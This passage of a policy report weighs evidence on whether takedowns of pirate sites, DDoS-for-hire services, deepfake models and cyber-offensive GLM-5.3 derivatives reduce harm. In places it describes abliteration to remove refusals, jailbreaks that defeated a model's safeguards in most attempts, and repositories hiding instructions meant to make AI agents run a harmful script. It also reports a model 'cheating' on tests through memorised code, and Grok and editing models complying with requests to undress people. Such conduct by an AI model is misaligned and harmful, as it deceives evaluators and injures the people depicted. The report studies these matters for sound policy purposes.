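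The Pirate Bay result is also hard to interpret. In the group that had used the site most, each person made about 220 fewer visits a month to The Pirate Bay and only about 22 more to other torrent sites. Some of them may have pirated less. But one visit can produce several downloads, and people selected for unusually heavy use in one quarter tend to use less in the next anyway.

Danaher and colleagues think blocking many sites worked better because it made searching harder. People probably know an alternative to one blocked site but may not know one when 19 are blocked. They think it less likely that a large round of blocking worked by frightening people, because in 2013 visits fell to sites that store pirated files but not to torrent sites, and fear should have reduced both.

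Timing could explain some of the difference. Netflix launched in Britain only in January 2012, so a Pirate Bay user who lost access that May had fewer good legal alternatives than someone blocked in 2014. Blocking 53 sites did not clearly have a larger effect than blocking 19.

Danaher and colleagues also reviewed studies from other countries. Blocking The Pirate Bay in the Netherlands produced no lasting fall in piracy. New link sites replaced Kino.to, a German site that linked to pirated video, after it was closed. Removing the files themselves had more effect. The closure of Megaupload, which stored over 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material, raised digital film revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent. When a private firm had pirated e-books taken down and removed from search results, sales of those titles rose by 15 per cent. Taking down one copy of a widely mirrored model is more like closing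 Kino.to than closing Megaupload, because the files remain available elsewhere.

In their case for friction, Kamachee and colleagues cite a rise of 11 to 14 per cent in legal sales when links to pirated content are removed from search results. They take this range from a 2023 policy article by Smith, not from an experiment. The closest experiment in Danaher and colleagues' review is a 2019 field trial by Sivan, Smith and Telang, which moved pirate links further down the search results without removing them. The trial supports the claim that making pirate links less visible increases legal viewing, but the review gives no percentage for the increase. Anyone using the 11 to 14 per cent range in a decision should first trace it to the underlying data.

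The film industry has an interest in these results, and the Motion Picture Association gives unrestricted gifts to the research centre behind the British study. Danaher told TorrentFreak (*Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*) that the centre guarantees his right to publish his results whether or not the studios like them. The Pirate Bay finding is some evidence of independence, because it is unwelcome to anyone campaigning for blocks.

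### Closing attack-for-hire sites

An attack-for-hire site floods a target with traffic until it stops responding, which is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and customers need almost no skill. Many are teenagers who want to disrupt an online exam or disconnect an opponent from a game.

In December 2022 the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized the web addresses of 48 of these services, about half of those then operating. A second wave in May 2023 hit 11 services, nine of which had already lost their addresses in the first. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), some of whom had worked with the police on the operation, measured the results in *Assessing the Aftermath*. They had no group of unaffected attackers for comparison, so they compared weekly attack counts with the counts expected from earlier trends and the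 time of year. The attack counts came from two networks of decoy machines, a security company's alerts and the services' own published totals.

After the first wave of seizures, attacks fell by 20 to 40 per cent for at most about six weeks. Attacks often fall around Christmas anyway, so the seizures may have caused only part of the drop. A six-week drop of that size, followed by a full recovery, prevents only about 2 to 5 per cent of a year's attacks. The second wave had no clear effect.

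Of the 48 services seized in the first wave, 25 reopened, half of them within 19 hours, usually at a web address very similar to the old one. The new addresses attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the old ones had. But the number of attacks recovered, and Vu and colleagues suggest that customers may have moved to newly opened services or other methods of attack. The drop in visits could therefore overstate how many customers gave up.

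Most customers were not technically sophisticated. Fewer than 3 per cent of visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy or VPN, and none came through Tor, a network that hides users' identities. Even so, about a quarter of the internet addresses in the records visited more than one of the seized sites, so many people who could not have carried out an attack themselves already knew where else to buy one.

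*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern after an earlier operation, the FBI's seizure of 15 attack-for-hire websites in December 2018. The study used five months of traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. Attack traffic fell only temporarily, and one service quickly resumed under a new address.

A much cheaper measure, costing a few thousand pounds, had a longer effect. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people who looked for these services that using them was illegal. According to earlier research that Vu and colleagues cite, attacks on British targets stayed flat for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared shortly after the advertisements stopped.

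### Forcing Kiwi Farms offline

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members organise harassment, often of transgender or disabled people. In August 2022 one of its targets, a Canadian activist, started a campaign to make technology companies stop serving it. On 3 September, Cloudflare stopped protecting the forum from DDoS attacks. Several other companies followed, including some of the largest internet carriers. The forum was completely offline for about a week in September and another in October, then returned.

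Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, compared the forum's activity before and after Cloudflare's withdrawal, using records from July to December 2022. Posts, active users and traffic all fell by about half and had not recovered by the end of the year. The researchers also found no significant change in activity on the forum's main rival, so members did not appear to have moved there in large numbers.

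Members did move within the forum's own network, trying other addresses when the main one failed and going to the forum's Telegram channels when every address failed. On some days the forum and its channels together carried more messages than the forum had before the campaign. Members soon returned when the forum reopened. Meanwhile, the campaigners lost interest within a few weeks after the first companies withdrew.

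About 87 per cent of casual users left, compared with roughly half of the core members. Some of the casual users would probably have left anyway. The 87 per cent figure also overstates the effect on harassment, because total activity fell by only about half. The members who stayed presumably did much more of the posting than those who left.

The campaign also brought many new members to the forum, and their posts became more toxic over their first few weeks. Searches for the forum rose sevenfold when Cloudflare withdrew, and total visits doubled the next day before falling sharply. A platform that announces the removal of a little-known model could similarly draw attention to it, and some people who had never heard of the model would then look for a mirror.

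### What makes an effect last

Closing many sources at once seems to help, but it isn't enough. Police seized about half of the attack-for-hire market in one day, yet attacks recovered in six weeks. Two services that claimed more than half of all attacks survived both waves of seizures, and small new ones opened.

Lawful substitutes probably explain much of the difference between piracy and attack-for-hire. Someone who wants to watch a film can pay Netflix for something similar, but there is no lawful way to knock a stranger offline. Whether an AI model has a lawful substitute depends on what the user wants from it. A novelist who uses an uncensored model to write violent scenes might be satisfied with an ordinary model that refuses slightly less than its rivals. Someone who wants help with extortion has no lawful alternative, so the piracy studies are a poor guide to whether that person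 will give up.

Closing a service that people must keep returning to has a lasting effect only if they don't find a reopened version or a replacement. In the first wave of seizures, 23 of the 48 attack-for-hire services never reopened, and at least two of their operators openly quit the business. The owner of Kiwi Farms, by contrast, was determined to keep it running. Vu and colleagues conclude that efforts to close a site are unlikely to work well against a dispersed community unless somebody arrests or otherwise deters the people who maintain the site.

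Legal risk can also discourage users, as long as they keep noticing it. In Danaher and colleagues' review, a Swedish law that made it easier to take pirates to court raised music sales by 36 per cent for six months, after which enforcement slackened and sales returned to normal. The British search advertisements also stopped working soon after they ended. A platform that deletes a model under its own rules does not make possessing the model riskier, so it cannot expect a similar effect unless the law also changes.

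### Applying the estimates to AI models

The nearest AI equivalent to these cases is Civitai's ban on models of real people. Some uploaders re-uploaded their models to Hugging Face, but this doesn't show how many casual users followed them there. Studies of other takedowns can help estimate that number, with some adjustments.

The largest adjustment is for people who already have the model. A customer of an attack-for-hire site must return for every attack, but someone who has downloaded a model never needs the source again. Finding a mirror also solves the problem permanently, whereas a film pirate who has lost a favourite site may have to search for each new film. For a downloadable model, the share of casual harm that a takedown prevents, earlier called *g*, is therefore:

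*g* = share of casual harm due to people who do not yet have the model × share of that harm that stops because they give up

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 casual users would each do the same amount of harm with a model over the next year. If 600 have already downloaded it and 30 per cent of the other 400 give up, the takedown stops 120 people, and *g* is 12 per cent. If all 1,000 had used the model through a website and 30 per cent gave up when it closed, *g* would be 30 per cent. If the platform had acted in the first week, when perhaps 50 people had downloaded the model, the takedown would have stopped 285 people instead of 120, at the same 30 per cent rate.

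The fall in attacks after the first wave of seizures lasted only six weeks, so it can't be used in place of the 30 per cent figure. A drop in visits to one site can't be used either.

People looking for a removed AI model could give up more readily than film pirates do. Installing a model is harder than clicking on a stream, and somebody who was only curious may not bother to search twice. A specialised derivative may have no mirrors. But many film pirates could move to Netflix, while someone who wants a model for an abusive purpose often has no acceptable lawful substitute, and so has more reason to keep looking. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

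Very large models are closer to the service cases, because most people can use them only through a company that hosts them. But any company with the weights and enough computing power can host the same model. If one host withdraws a model while five others keep it, the result will probably resemble the Pirate Bay block, since many users will already know another source. If all six withdraw it, users will have to find an obscure host, settle for a smaller model, or rent a powerful machine and install the model themselves.

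The table gives starting estimates for four kinds of removal. The ranges are judgements based on the cases above, and nobody has measured them for AI models. They apply only to casual users whose access the removal interrupts, so for downloadable models they still need to be multiplied by the share of harm caused by people who don't already have a copy.

| Removal | Closest case | Share who give up for good |
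|---|---|---|
| One copy of a downloadable model, with mirrors easy to find | The Pirate Bay block | 0–10% |
| Every copy on the main platforms, with continued removal of new ones | The 2013 and 2014 piracy blocks | 10–40% |
| One website that runs a model, with similar sites still open | The attack-for-hire seizures | 0–10% |
| Every major host of a model too large for home computers | Kiwi Farms, though the match is loose | 25–60% |

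The second range is wide because the piracy studies show that behaviour changed but not how many people stopped. If the platforms remove everything only once, the first range is the safer estimate after a few months.

The fourth range has the weakest support. Kiwi Farms lost about half its activity, but its members were attached to that community, while a person who wants a capable model may be content with any of several. If other hosts still offer a comparable model, the estimate should be much closer to the third row.

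## Judging removal of sexual deepfake models

The friction argument is strongest for sexual deepfakes. Large numbers of people make them, many with little skill, and preventing any one image spares the person it would have depicted. But how much a takedown achieves depends on what the platform removes. Some models are small add-ons called LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), which teach a general image model to depict one particular person. About 20 photographs are enough to train one. Undressing tools, which usually run on a website or in an app, don't need an add-on for each victim. The user uploads a single photograph of anybody, and the tool returns a nude version.

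### Who makes them

In defending friction, Kamachee and colleagues write that many perpetrators are minors with little skill. They cite a 2025 article by Alexander about deepfake cyberbullying among students. People who bully classmates are nearly always minors, so the article is weak evidence about perpetrators in general.

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) cites reports from nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023 of students using undressing tools to make sexual images of classmates. This is enough to conclude that many perpetrators are minors, but not that most are. Students who use an undressing website don't download a model, so deleting the model from a hosting platform affects them only if the website's operator didn't keep a copy.

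Medeiros and colleagues also compared 282,154 comments from a 4chan board with 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, all from June to November 2025. The undressing model mentioned most often on 4chan came up 1,049 times there and 18 times on Reddit. Reddit users were more likely to see advertisements for commercial undressing apps, and the researchers found links to 54 of these apps. Removing a model file therefore mostly affects the more skilled 4chan users, because the less skilled Reddit users depend on services.

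People without skill can also learn from others or pay for help. Medeiros and colleagues linked forum members who teach others to 56 per cent of the cases in which a newcomer started making images. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) studied 4,847 paid requests on Civitai, most of them for LoRAs, and found that the average payment for the sexual ones was $6.

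The choice of model to remove also affects which victims benefit. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 sexual deepfakes from 4chan's board for adult requests over 41 days in early 2026. They found that 56 per cent showed people who were not celebrities. Earlier studies put that share at about 5 per cent, but the difference is partly because an important one covered a site that allowed only celebrities.

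By contrast, the add-on models that people shared on the board overwhelmingly depicted female celebrities. A ban on models of real people therefore protects celebrities most. Private individuals are more at risk from general tools that work from one photograph, and such a ban does not cover those tools.

### Civitai's ban and its aftermath

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found almost 35,000 deepfake models of real people, mostly on Civitai. The models had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of the roughly 2,000 examined closely, 96 per cent targeted women.

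404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* describes how Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, first stopped people earning money from content that showed real people and made that content harder to find. The site lost its card processor anyway. From 23 May 2025, users could no longer buy the on-site currency they spent on generating images, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The same month, Civitai banned every model designed to depict a real person.

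Civitai gave uploaders short notice before deleting the models. Users had already begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord, and the notice sped up their work. 404 Media reported that they re-uploaded over 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. Others moved their models to Tensor.Art, a similar site that soon announced its own restrictions.

Hugging Face forbids sexual content made without consent, but Kamachee and colleagues report that some of the re-uploaded models stayed up for nearly five months despite several removal requests, and that others remained after later removals. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models on the platform with explicit file names, all designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities.

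Cui and colleagues found that 98.7 per cent of the models people shared on the 4chan board were on a single separate archive site. The original hosts had deleted 63 per cent of those models, yet anyone could still download them from the archive. For people on that board, a deletion by Civitai therefore changed little beyond where they downloaded the model. But closing the archive would interrupt access to nearly all the models at once, at least until somebody opened another.

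All of these figures count files, so they don't show how many images people made before and after the ban, or how many users gave up. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* called the ban a serious setback for people making sexual deepfakes, but the article appeared just after Civitai announced the ban. This was a reasonable prediction, but nobody has since tested it.

There are two reasons to think the ban had some effect. First, the 5,000 re-uploaded models are only about a seventh of the 35,000 that Hawkins and colleagues had counted, although the two counts may not use the same definition and the most popular models were probably the most likely to be re-uploaded. Second, Civitai let visitors generate images on its site, and a copy of the model file on Hugging Face is little use to someone who relied on that generator and has no suitable computer.

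However, Medeiros and colleagues found that sharing of models and other resources on 4chan spiked briefly after Civitai's removals, which they call "possible displacement". Their records begin on 9 June 2025, after the announcement, so they have no normal month to compare the spike with.

Later work on Civitai doesn't settle the matter, because Ghosh and colleagues' data end on 30 January 2025, four months before the ban. The data do cover a narrower rule from August 2024, which prohibited paid requests for depictions of real people. Such requests continued, and some were still on the site when the researchers wrote up their results in 2026. A ban doesn't slow users down if the platform doesn't enforce it, so anyone judging a takedown should check that the models are gone.

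### What happened when a deepfake site closed

The best study of displacement in this field concerns a site for sharing deepfakes, not a model. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recounts that Reddit banned a deepfake forum with over 90,000 subscribers in February 2018, and many members then moved to a new site, MrDeepFakes. That site closed on 5 May 2025, when a service provider withdrew. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones.

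In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured what happened next on 4chan and two other forums. They used activity in each forum's other pornography sections to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without the closure and the new law. Actual activity was higher. One forum had about 737 more deepfake posts a week than expected, and 4chan's request board had about 3,294 more posts of all kinds. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86 per cent asked for sexual deepfakes.

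Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that users mostly moved elsewhere. But MrDeepFakes averaged only about 134 posts a week over seven years (about 48,700 in total). Unless it was far busier at the end, relocated posts can't explain an increase of 737 a week on a single forum. Image and video generators were also improving during those months, which would raise deepfake activity without affecting ordinary pornography. The increase on that forum also began in March, before either event.

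Based on the study, a large, lasting fall in deepfake activity on those three forums is very unlikely. This includes the four months after Civitai's ban, since the data run to the end of September 2025. The study can't show how many former MrDeepFakes users stopped. People who lost access to that site kept whatever models they had.

### The Hugging Face experiment

In July 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study of undressing tools on Hugging Face Spaces. Spaces are pages where visitors can run a model in their browser for free, without installing anything. The study describes three tests.

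First they had a language model read the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3 per cent checked the output for sexual content, and none checked what users had typed or uploaded. The test covered nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter to Hugging Face from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026).

They then prompted each of the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces to make the person in an AI-generated photograph topless. Seven did so in response to a plainly worded request. These were general editing models, so no special sexual derivative was needed.

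For the last test, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces as decoys. Visitors could submit a photograph and an instruction, but got only an error message. In one week the decoys received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages, and 73 per cent of them were sexual. Of the sexual submissions, 83 per cent were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photograph. These made up about 650 requests, or 60 per cent of all submissions.

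Recognisable people made up only 3.6 per cent of the requests, which supports the finding from 4chan that most targets are private individuals. The researchers could not tell how many of the photographs showed real people rather than AI-generated ones. They classed 6.7 per cent of the sexual requests as targeting a minor. A follow-up note by Bouchaud and Faddoul, in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, gives a figure of up to 4.5 per cent, apparently as a share of all submissions.

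The experiment is good evidence that convenience attracts misuse. The decoys had no reputation and no sexual branding, yet people found them within days and tried to use them for abuse. Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73 per cent a lower bound, since a Space that advertised undressing would attract more such requests. But the figure could be too high for ordinary editing tools, because people whose requests other tools have refused have more reason to try every new Space than people with an innocent task, who can use any editor. Someone who got an error may also have reworded the request and sent it again, and so been counted twice.

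The experiment doesn't measure what happens after a removal, because nobody removed anything. Every visitor to a decoy was in the same position as someone whose tool had stopped working, so it would have been useful to know what they did next. But the researchers, for good ethical reasons, recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so they couldn't tell whether a visitor gave up or opened the next Space on the list a few seconds later.

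Many tools for making sexual deepfakes were available outside Hugging Face. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) identified nearly 200 undressing programs that people without technical skill could use. Apple and Google have begun removing apps that advertise undressing, but *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) points out that ordinary face-swapping apps can also produce sexual images.

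### Stable Diffusion 2 and Grok

When a new version of Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models, was worse at sexual images, users shared far fewer adult derivatives of it than of earlier versions. Stability AI trained the 1.x versions on data that included pornography, but filtered adult material out of the training data for version 2.0, which it released in November 2022. Kamachee and colleagues later counted 37,075 derivatives of 1.x on Civitai with a tag for sexual or other adult content, but only 186 of 2.x.

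This evidence is about filtering rather than removal, because version 1.x stayed available and people who wanted sexual images could keep using it. In July 2023 Stability AI released SDXL, a newer model that again produced sexual images readily and has 19,015 adult derivatives.

The comparison also exaggerates how much the filter discouraged sexual use in particular. Kamachee and colleagues give the ratio of adult to other derivatives as 0.49 for 1.x and 0.20 for 2.x. From these ratios, 1.x had about 76,000 other derivatives and 2.x about 930, so version 2 was unpopular in general. Adult derivatives were about 200 times rarer for version 2, but other derivatives were also about 80 times rarer. Some users said they had abandoned version 2 because of the filter, which could explain part of this.

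Still, few people retrained version 2 for sexual images while an easier model was available. A takedown could have a similar effect if it left only models that needed such retraining. But as long as a copy of the easier model is easy to find, users will probably choose it, as they did in 2022.

The easier model can be a closed one. In late December 2025, it became common for X users to ask Grok, the closed AI model built into the social network, to undress women in photographs. Kamachee and colleagues cite a count of 7,751 sexualised images in one hour in January 2026, supposedly the peak. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 million over 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The second figure averages over 11,000 an hour, which is higher than that peak, so the two counts must use different definitions or methods.

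Even the lower figure is far larger than the 24,105 items that Cui and colleagues collected from 4chan in 41 days, though many of the Grok images were probably less explicit. A closed model that accepts such requests can therefore replace an open one for a casual user, who needs only an account and a photograph. There is no evidence that the people using Grok had lost access to open models. Grok's developer can also restrict it at any time, so its usefulness as a substitute can change from week to week.

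### Whether the law reaches hosting platforms

From 2 December 2026, the European Union will ban AI systems that are designed to make sexual images of people without their consent or that lack reasonable safeguards against making them. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The law still needed formal adoption when Bouchaud and Semenzin described it, but it entered into force on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

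Bouchaud and Semenzin describe the ban as targeting companies that develop these systems and people who use them to make such images. They do not list platforms that only store model files. A Hugging Face Space is harder to classify because Hugging Face runs the model on its machines but someone else publishes the page, so either might count as the provider. A platform that operates its own undressing tool would have little basis for arguing that the ban does not apply to it.

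British law has focused on images and the people who make or share them. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess and reduce their users' exposure to illegal content, which applies more clearly to a site full of deepfakes than to one that stores models. According to Medeiros and colleagues, the law criminalises generating such images but does not deter people who distribute the tools. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* also mentions British steps towards banning undressing apps. A platform with British users should check whether that ban is in force and whether it covers model hosts.

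In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove reported images, but not the models that made them. The Arkansas law on image generators applies to their providers and developers. So when a platform that only stores a deepfake model removes it, the platform is in most cases still acting under its own rules.

### Estimates for the four questions

The ranges below cover a LoRA of one real person and an undressing tool that runs on a website. They are judgements, and a platform's own records should replace them where possible.

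**Number of misusers.** The models Hawkins and colleagues counted averaged about 430 downloads each. Some downloads were repeats, and some users made nothing sexual, so 20 to 400 misusers is a reasonable range for a typical LoRA. A popular one could have thousands. For undressing tools, the 650 or so abusive requests to the decoys would have come from 65 to 325 people if each person made two to ten. At the high end, Kamachee and colleagues cite a count of 24 million visitors to 34 undressing services in September 2023, or about 700,000 per service.

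Ghosh and colleagues found that the most active fifth of requesters posted 56 per cent of the paid requests for deepfakes on Civitai. Even if everyone in that fifth was persistent, the other requesters posted 44 per cent. Undressing tools need less skill, so casual users probably cause a larger share of the harm from those tools.

The evidence on users switching to alternatives gives no reason to raise the earlier estimates of how many casual users give up, so the table uses those estimates unchanged.

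A user who succeeds even once can seriously harm the person in the image. Medeiros and colleagues cite at least 600 identified victims and one case with more than 60. If all 600 come from the school incidents, that is about seven per school.

| Question | LoRA of one real person | Undressing tool on a website |
|---|---|---|
| How many people would misuse it through this source? | 20–400 in total for a typical model | From about 50 a week to hundreds of thousands a month |
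| How much of the harm do casual users cause? | 40–70% | 60–90% |
| How many casual users give up instead of using something else? | 0–10% if one site acts; 10–40% if all the main sites keep acting | 0–10% if one tool closes; 10–40% if platforms, app stores and search engines keep acting |
| How much harm does one successful user do? | Serious harm to one person, usually a celebrity | Serious harm to between one and ten people, usually private individuals, and occasionally to dozens |

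The estimate for a LoRA also has to account for people who already have the file. If people without a copy would cause 30 to 70 per cent of future casual harm, removing the LoRA from one site prevents at most about 5 per cent of the harm done with it, and keeping it off all the main sites prevents 1 to 20 per cent.

Visitors to an undressing website don't have a copy of the model, so they can't keep using it after the site closes. Closing one tool prevents up to 9 per cent of the harm its users would otherwise do, and sustained action against such tools everywhere prevents between 6 and 36 per cent. If a mainstream chatbot starts accepting undressing requests, as Grok did, even sustained action could prevent very little.

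## Judging removal of models modified for cyberattacks

The case for removing a model is harder to judge for cyberattacks than for sexual deepfakes because cyberattackers range from beginners to state agencies, and beginners have usually done far less damage. If an open-weight model now lets beginners do serious damage, slowing them down matters more than it used to.

### How capable the models are

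GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI), was the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks in autumn 2026. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks in August to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic released only to selected users because it is good at writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives the main results. In a test on the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On a harder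 test, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4 per cent of the time and Mythos 6 per cent. Two other popular open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero.

The work can also be cheap. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a trial in which a smaller version of GLM-5.3 built an exploit from two publicly known flaws. It took eight hours of computing, $20.40 and 20 minutes of human attention. The person involved was presumably an expert, and a beginner might not know what to ask for or how to tell whether the exploit worked.

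The security firm Irregular tested the official version of GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* notes that the tests were not identical.

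Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that reviewers examined, the model used code it had memorized in training. Its scores on well-known software may therefore overstate how well it could find flaws in a company's private code.

Open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model, released in June, had cyber capabilities similar to those of a closed Anthropic model from February. The Straits Times reports an official US estimate that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, is also about four months behind.

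Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial interest in its warnings, but CAISI and Irregular also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models. The article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat, and cites a joint American and British evaluation of Kimi K3. Kimi K3 scored zero on Anthropic's harder test, which is consistent with that suggestion. The score also means that someone who loses access to GLM-5.3 can't yet switch to just any open-weight model for the hardest tasks.

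### The removal of a GLM-5.3 derivative

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a derivative of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Abliteration is a way of removing a model's trained refusals.

Hugging Face's policy forbids content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code, according to the copy in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. It does not forbid uncensored models as such. Stokel-Walker points out that a model with its safeguards removed wasn't necessarily designed for attacks, but in this case the uploader had put that purpose in the model's name.

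Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed this model and not others. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* reports that the publication Hive Security attributed the removal to a breach of the content policy and stressed that nothing linked the removal to Nvidia, which had agreed to buy Hugging Face. A policy breach is a plausible reason, but it doesn't explain why similar models stayed up.

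On 11 November the same uploader still had another uncensored version of GLM-5.3 on the platform. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, and the uploader claimed it refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Other accounts offered derivatives of DeepSeek V4.1 and other models for offensive use. One described its GLM-5.3 derivative as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed the model had produced working ransomware. Nobody appears to have checked these claims independently.

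The friction argument depends on a takedown making access harder, and this one hardly did. Anyone who reached the deleted page could find an equivalent model on the same site, perhaps from the same uploader. If misuse continued at the same rate, we couldn't infer how persistent casual users are, because they didn't need to be persistent. The case is better evidence about enforcement, since Hugging Face applied its rule to one openly labelled model but had not applied it to others labelled almost as plainly.

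The derivative may also have added little to the original. The official GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 attacks. But in Anthropic's tests, according to Tom's Hardware, the official version refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, while an uncensored version refused only 6 per cent. Irregular and Anthropic probably presented their requests differently. Even so, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts with simple methods. A ready-made derivative saves a beginner learning those methods, which is a real but modest convenience.

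### What consistent removal would change

Hugging Face could start by removing every model whose description advertises attacks. The uploaders would probably rename them. A beginner searching for a hacking model would then find fewer results and would need to know that an ordinary uncensored GLM-5.3 does much the same thing. Press coverage of GLM-5.3 has made that fairly easy to learn.

Removing every uncensored GLM-5.3, whatever its label, would do more. It would be far easier than removing thousands of uncensored models of every kind, and it would cover the open-weight family that currently does best on the hardest tasks. But Hugging Face would need a new rule, or a much broader reading of "designed". GitHub's narrower rule bans content that directly supports attacks already causing harm, and exempts content that also has a legitimate use. Most uncensored models would stay up under a rule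 like that.

Hugging Face has acted more consistently where a file was itself malicious. Researchers at Malspark found five repositories containing either a trojan (malware disguised as something useful) or hidden instructions meant to make AI agents run a harmful script. Several repository names included "uncensored" or "cyber". By 29 November all five were disabled, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). But a file with the same digital fingerprint as one of the malicious files was still on Ollama, where it had 173 downloads. Ollama could have found it automatically if the two platforms shared fingerprints of removed files.

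These infected files also make it riskier to look for a mirror. A beginner whose usual source is gone may download from an unknown account and get a trojan. That risk might discourage some people from looking, but the trojans would harm security students and hobbyists as well as would-be attackers.

Hugging Face's terms allow immediate action and, according to ConductAtlas, set no notice period. The platform can therefore remove models without giving users time to organise an archive. Civitai gave its users that time before its ban. Some users are already saving copies for other reasons. Qazinform reports that a technology blogger, worried about Hugging Face's future under Nvidia, urged people to download GLM-5.3 and other models while they could.

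### Beginners, buyers and skilled teams

Whether consistent removal prevents attacks depends on how attackers get their models. Some are beginners who download a packaged tool and run it themselves. Others buy a service from someone more capable. Skilled teams find, modify and run models on their own.

Beginners are the most likely to give up after a takedown, but many of them could never have run the full GLM-5.3. Running an uncensored version at a useful speed takes enormous computing power, according to Tom's Hardware. A beginner would have to use the smaller version, rent machines or find someone else who runs the model. For the largest models, hardware requirements may therefore keep out more beginners than takedowns do.

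Beginners can also ask for help. According to Puresource News, researchers at the security company Alice found a cybercrime forum user asking how to get round AI safeguards for scam calls. Someone replied by pointing the user to the free program that automates the removal of refusals. Taking down a ready-made derivative would not have affected this person, as long as they could install the program.

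Hughes and colleagues found that beginners gained little from AI coding tools, but this finding may be out of date because it predates open-weight models that can complete several stages of an attack by themselves. Nobody has yet measured how much damage beginners do with GLM-5.3.

People who buy services don't need to download a model. 10a Labs found 110 software projects that connected uncensored models to the messaging app Telegram, including some for cybersecurity. A person with no technical skill can use one of these models by typing into a chat. The firm also found at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to cybercriminals, among the projects that used an uncensored model or the service of one commercial provider.

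A seller needs only one copy of a model to serve all its customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 beginners download a model for attacks, 20 skilled teams use it, and 500 other criminals pay one seller for access. All the main platforms then remove the model. The seller has a copy on a private server, so the 500 customers are unaffected. If 30 per cent of the beginners can't find another copy, the takedown stops 60 of the 720 attackers, or about 8 per cent. If 40 of those 60 then pay the same seller for access, the takedown stops only 20, or about 3 per cent, and the seller earns more than before.

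Arresting that seller would interrupt all the customers at once. But it might not stop them for long, since attacks soon recovered after police seized attack-for-hire sites.

Criminal marketplaces also resell access to leading closed commercial models, according to ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides*. Some of that access may be stolen. In October 2026 attackers broke into an old system belonging to the coding tool OpenCode and took customers' keys for OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*. Several developers were then billed for requests they hadn't made. Criminals still have reason to want an open-weight model, because a stolen key can be cancelled and doesn't remove the closed model's safeguards.

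Skilled teams lose almost nothing when a platform removes a modified model, because they can make it again. The security researcher Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but that private AI systems could transform it by helping with many tasks at once. If so, the largest increase in harm may come from groups that a takedown would barely affect.

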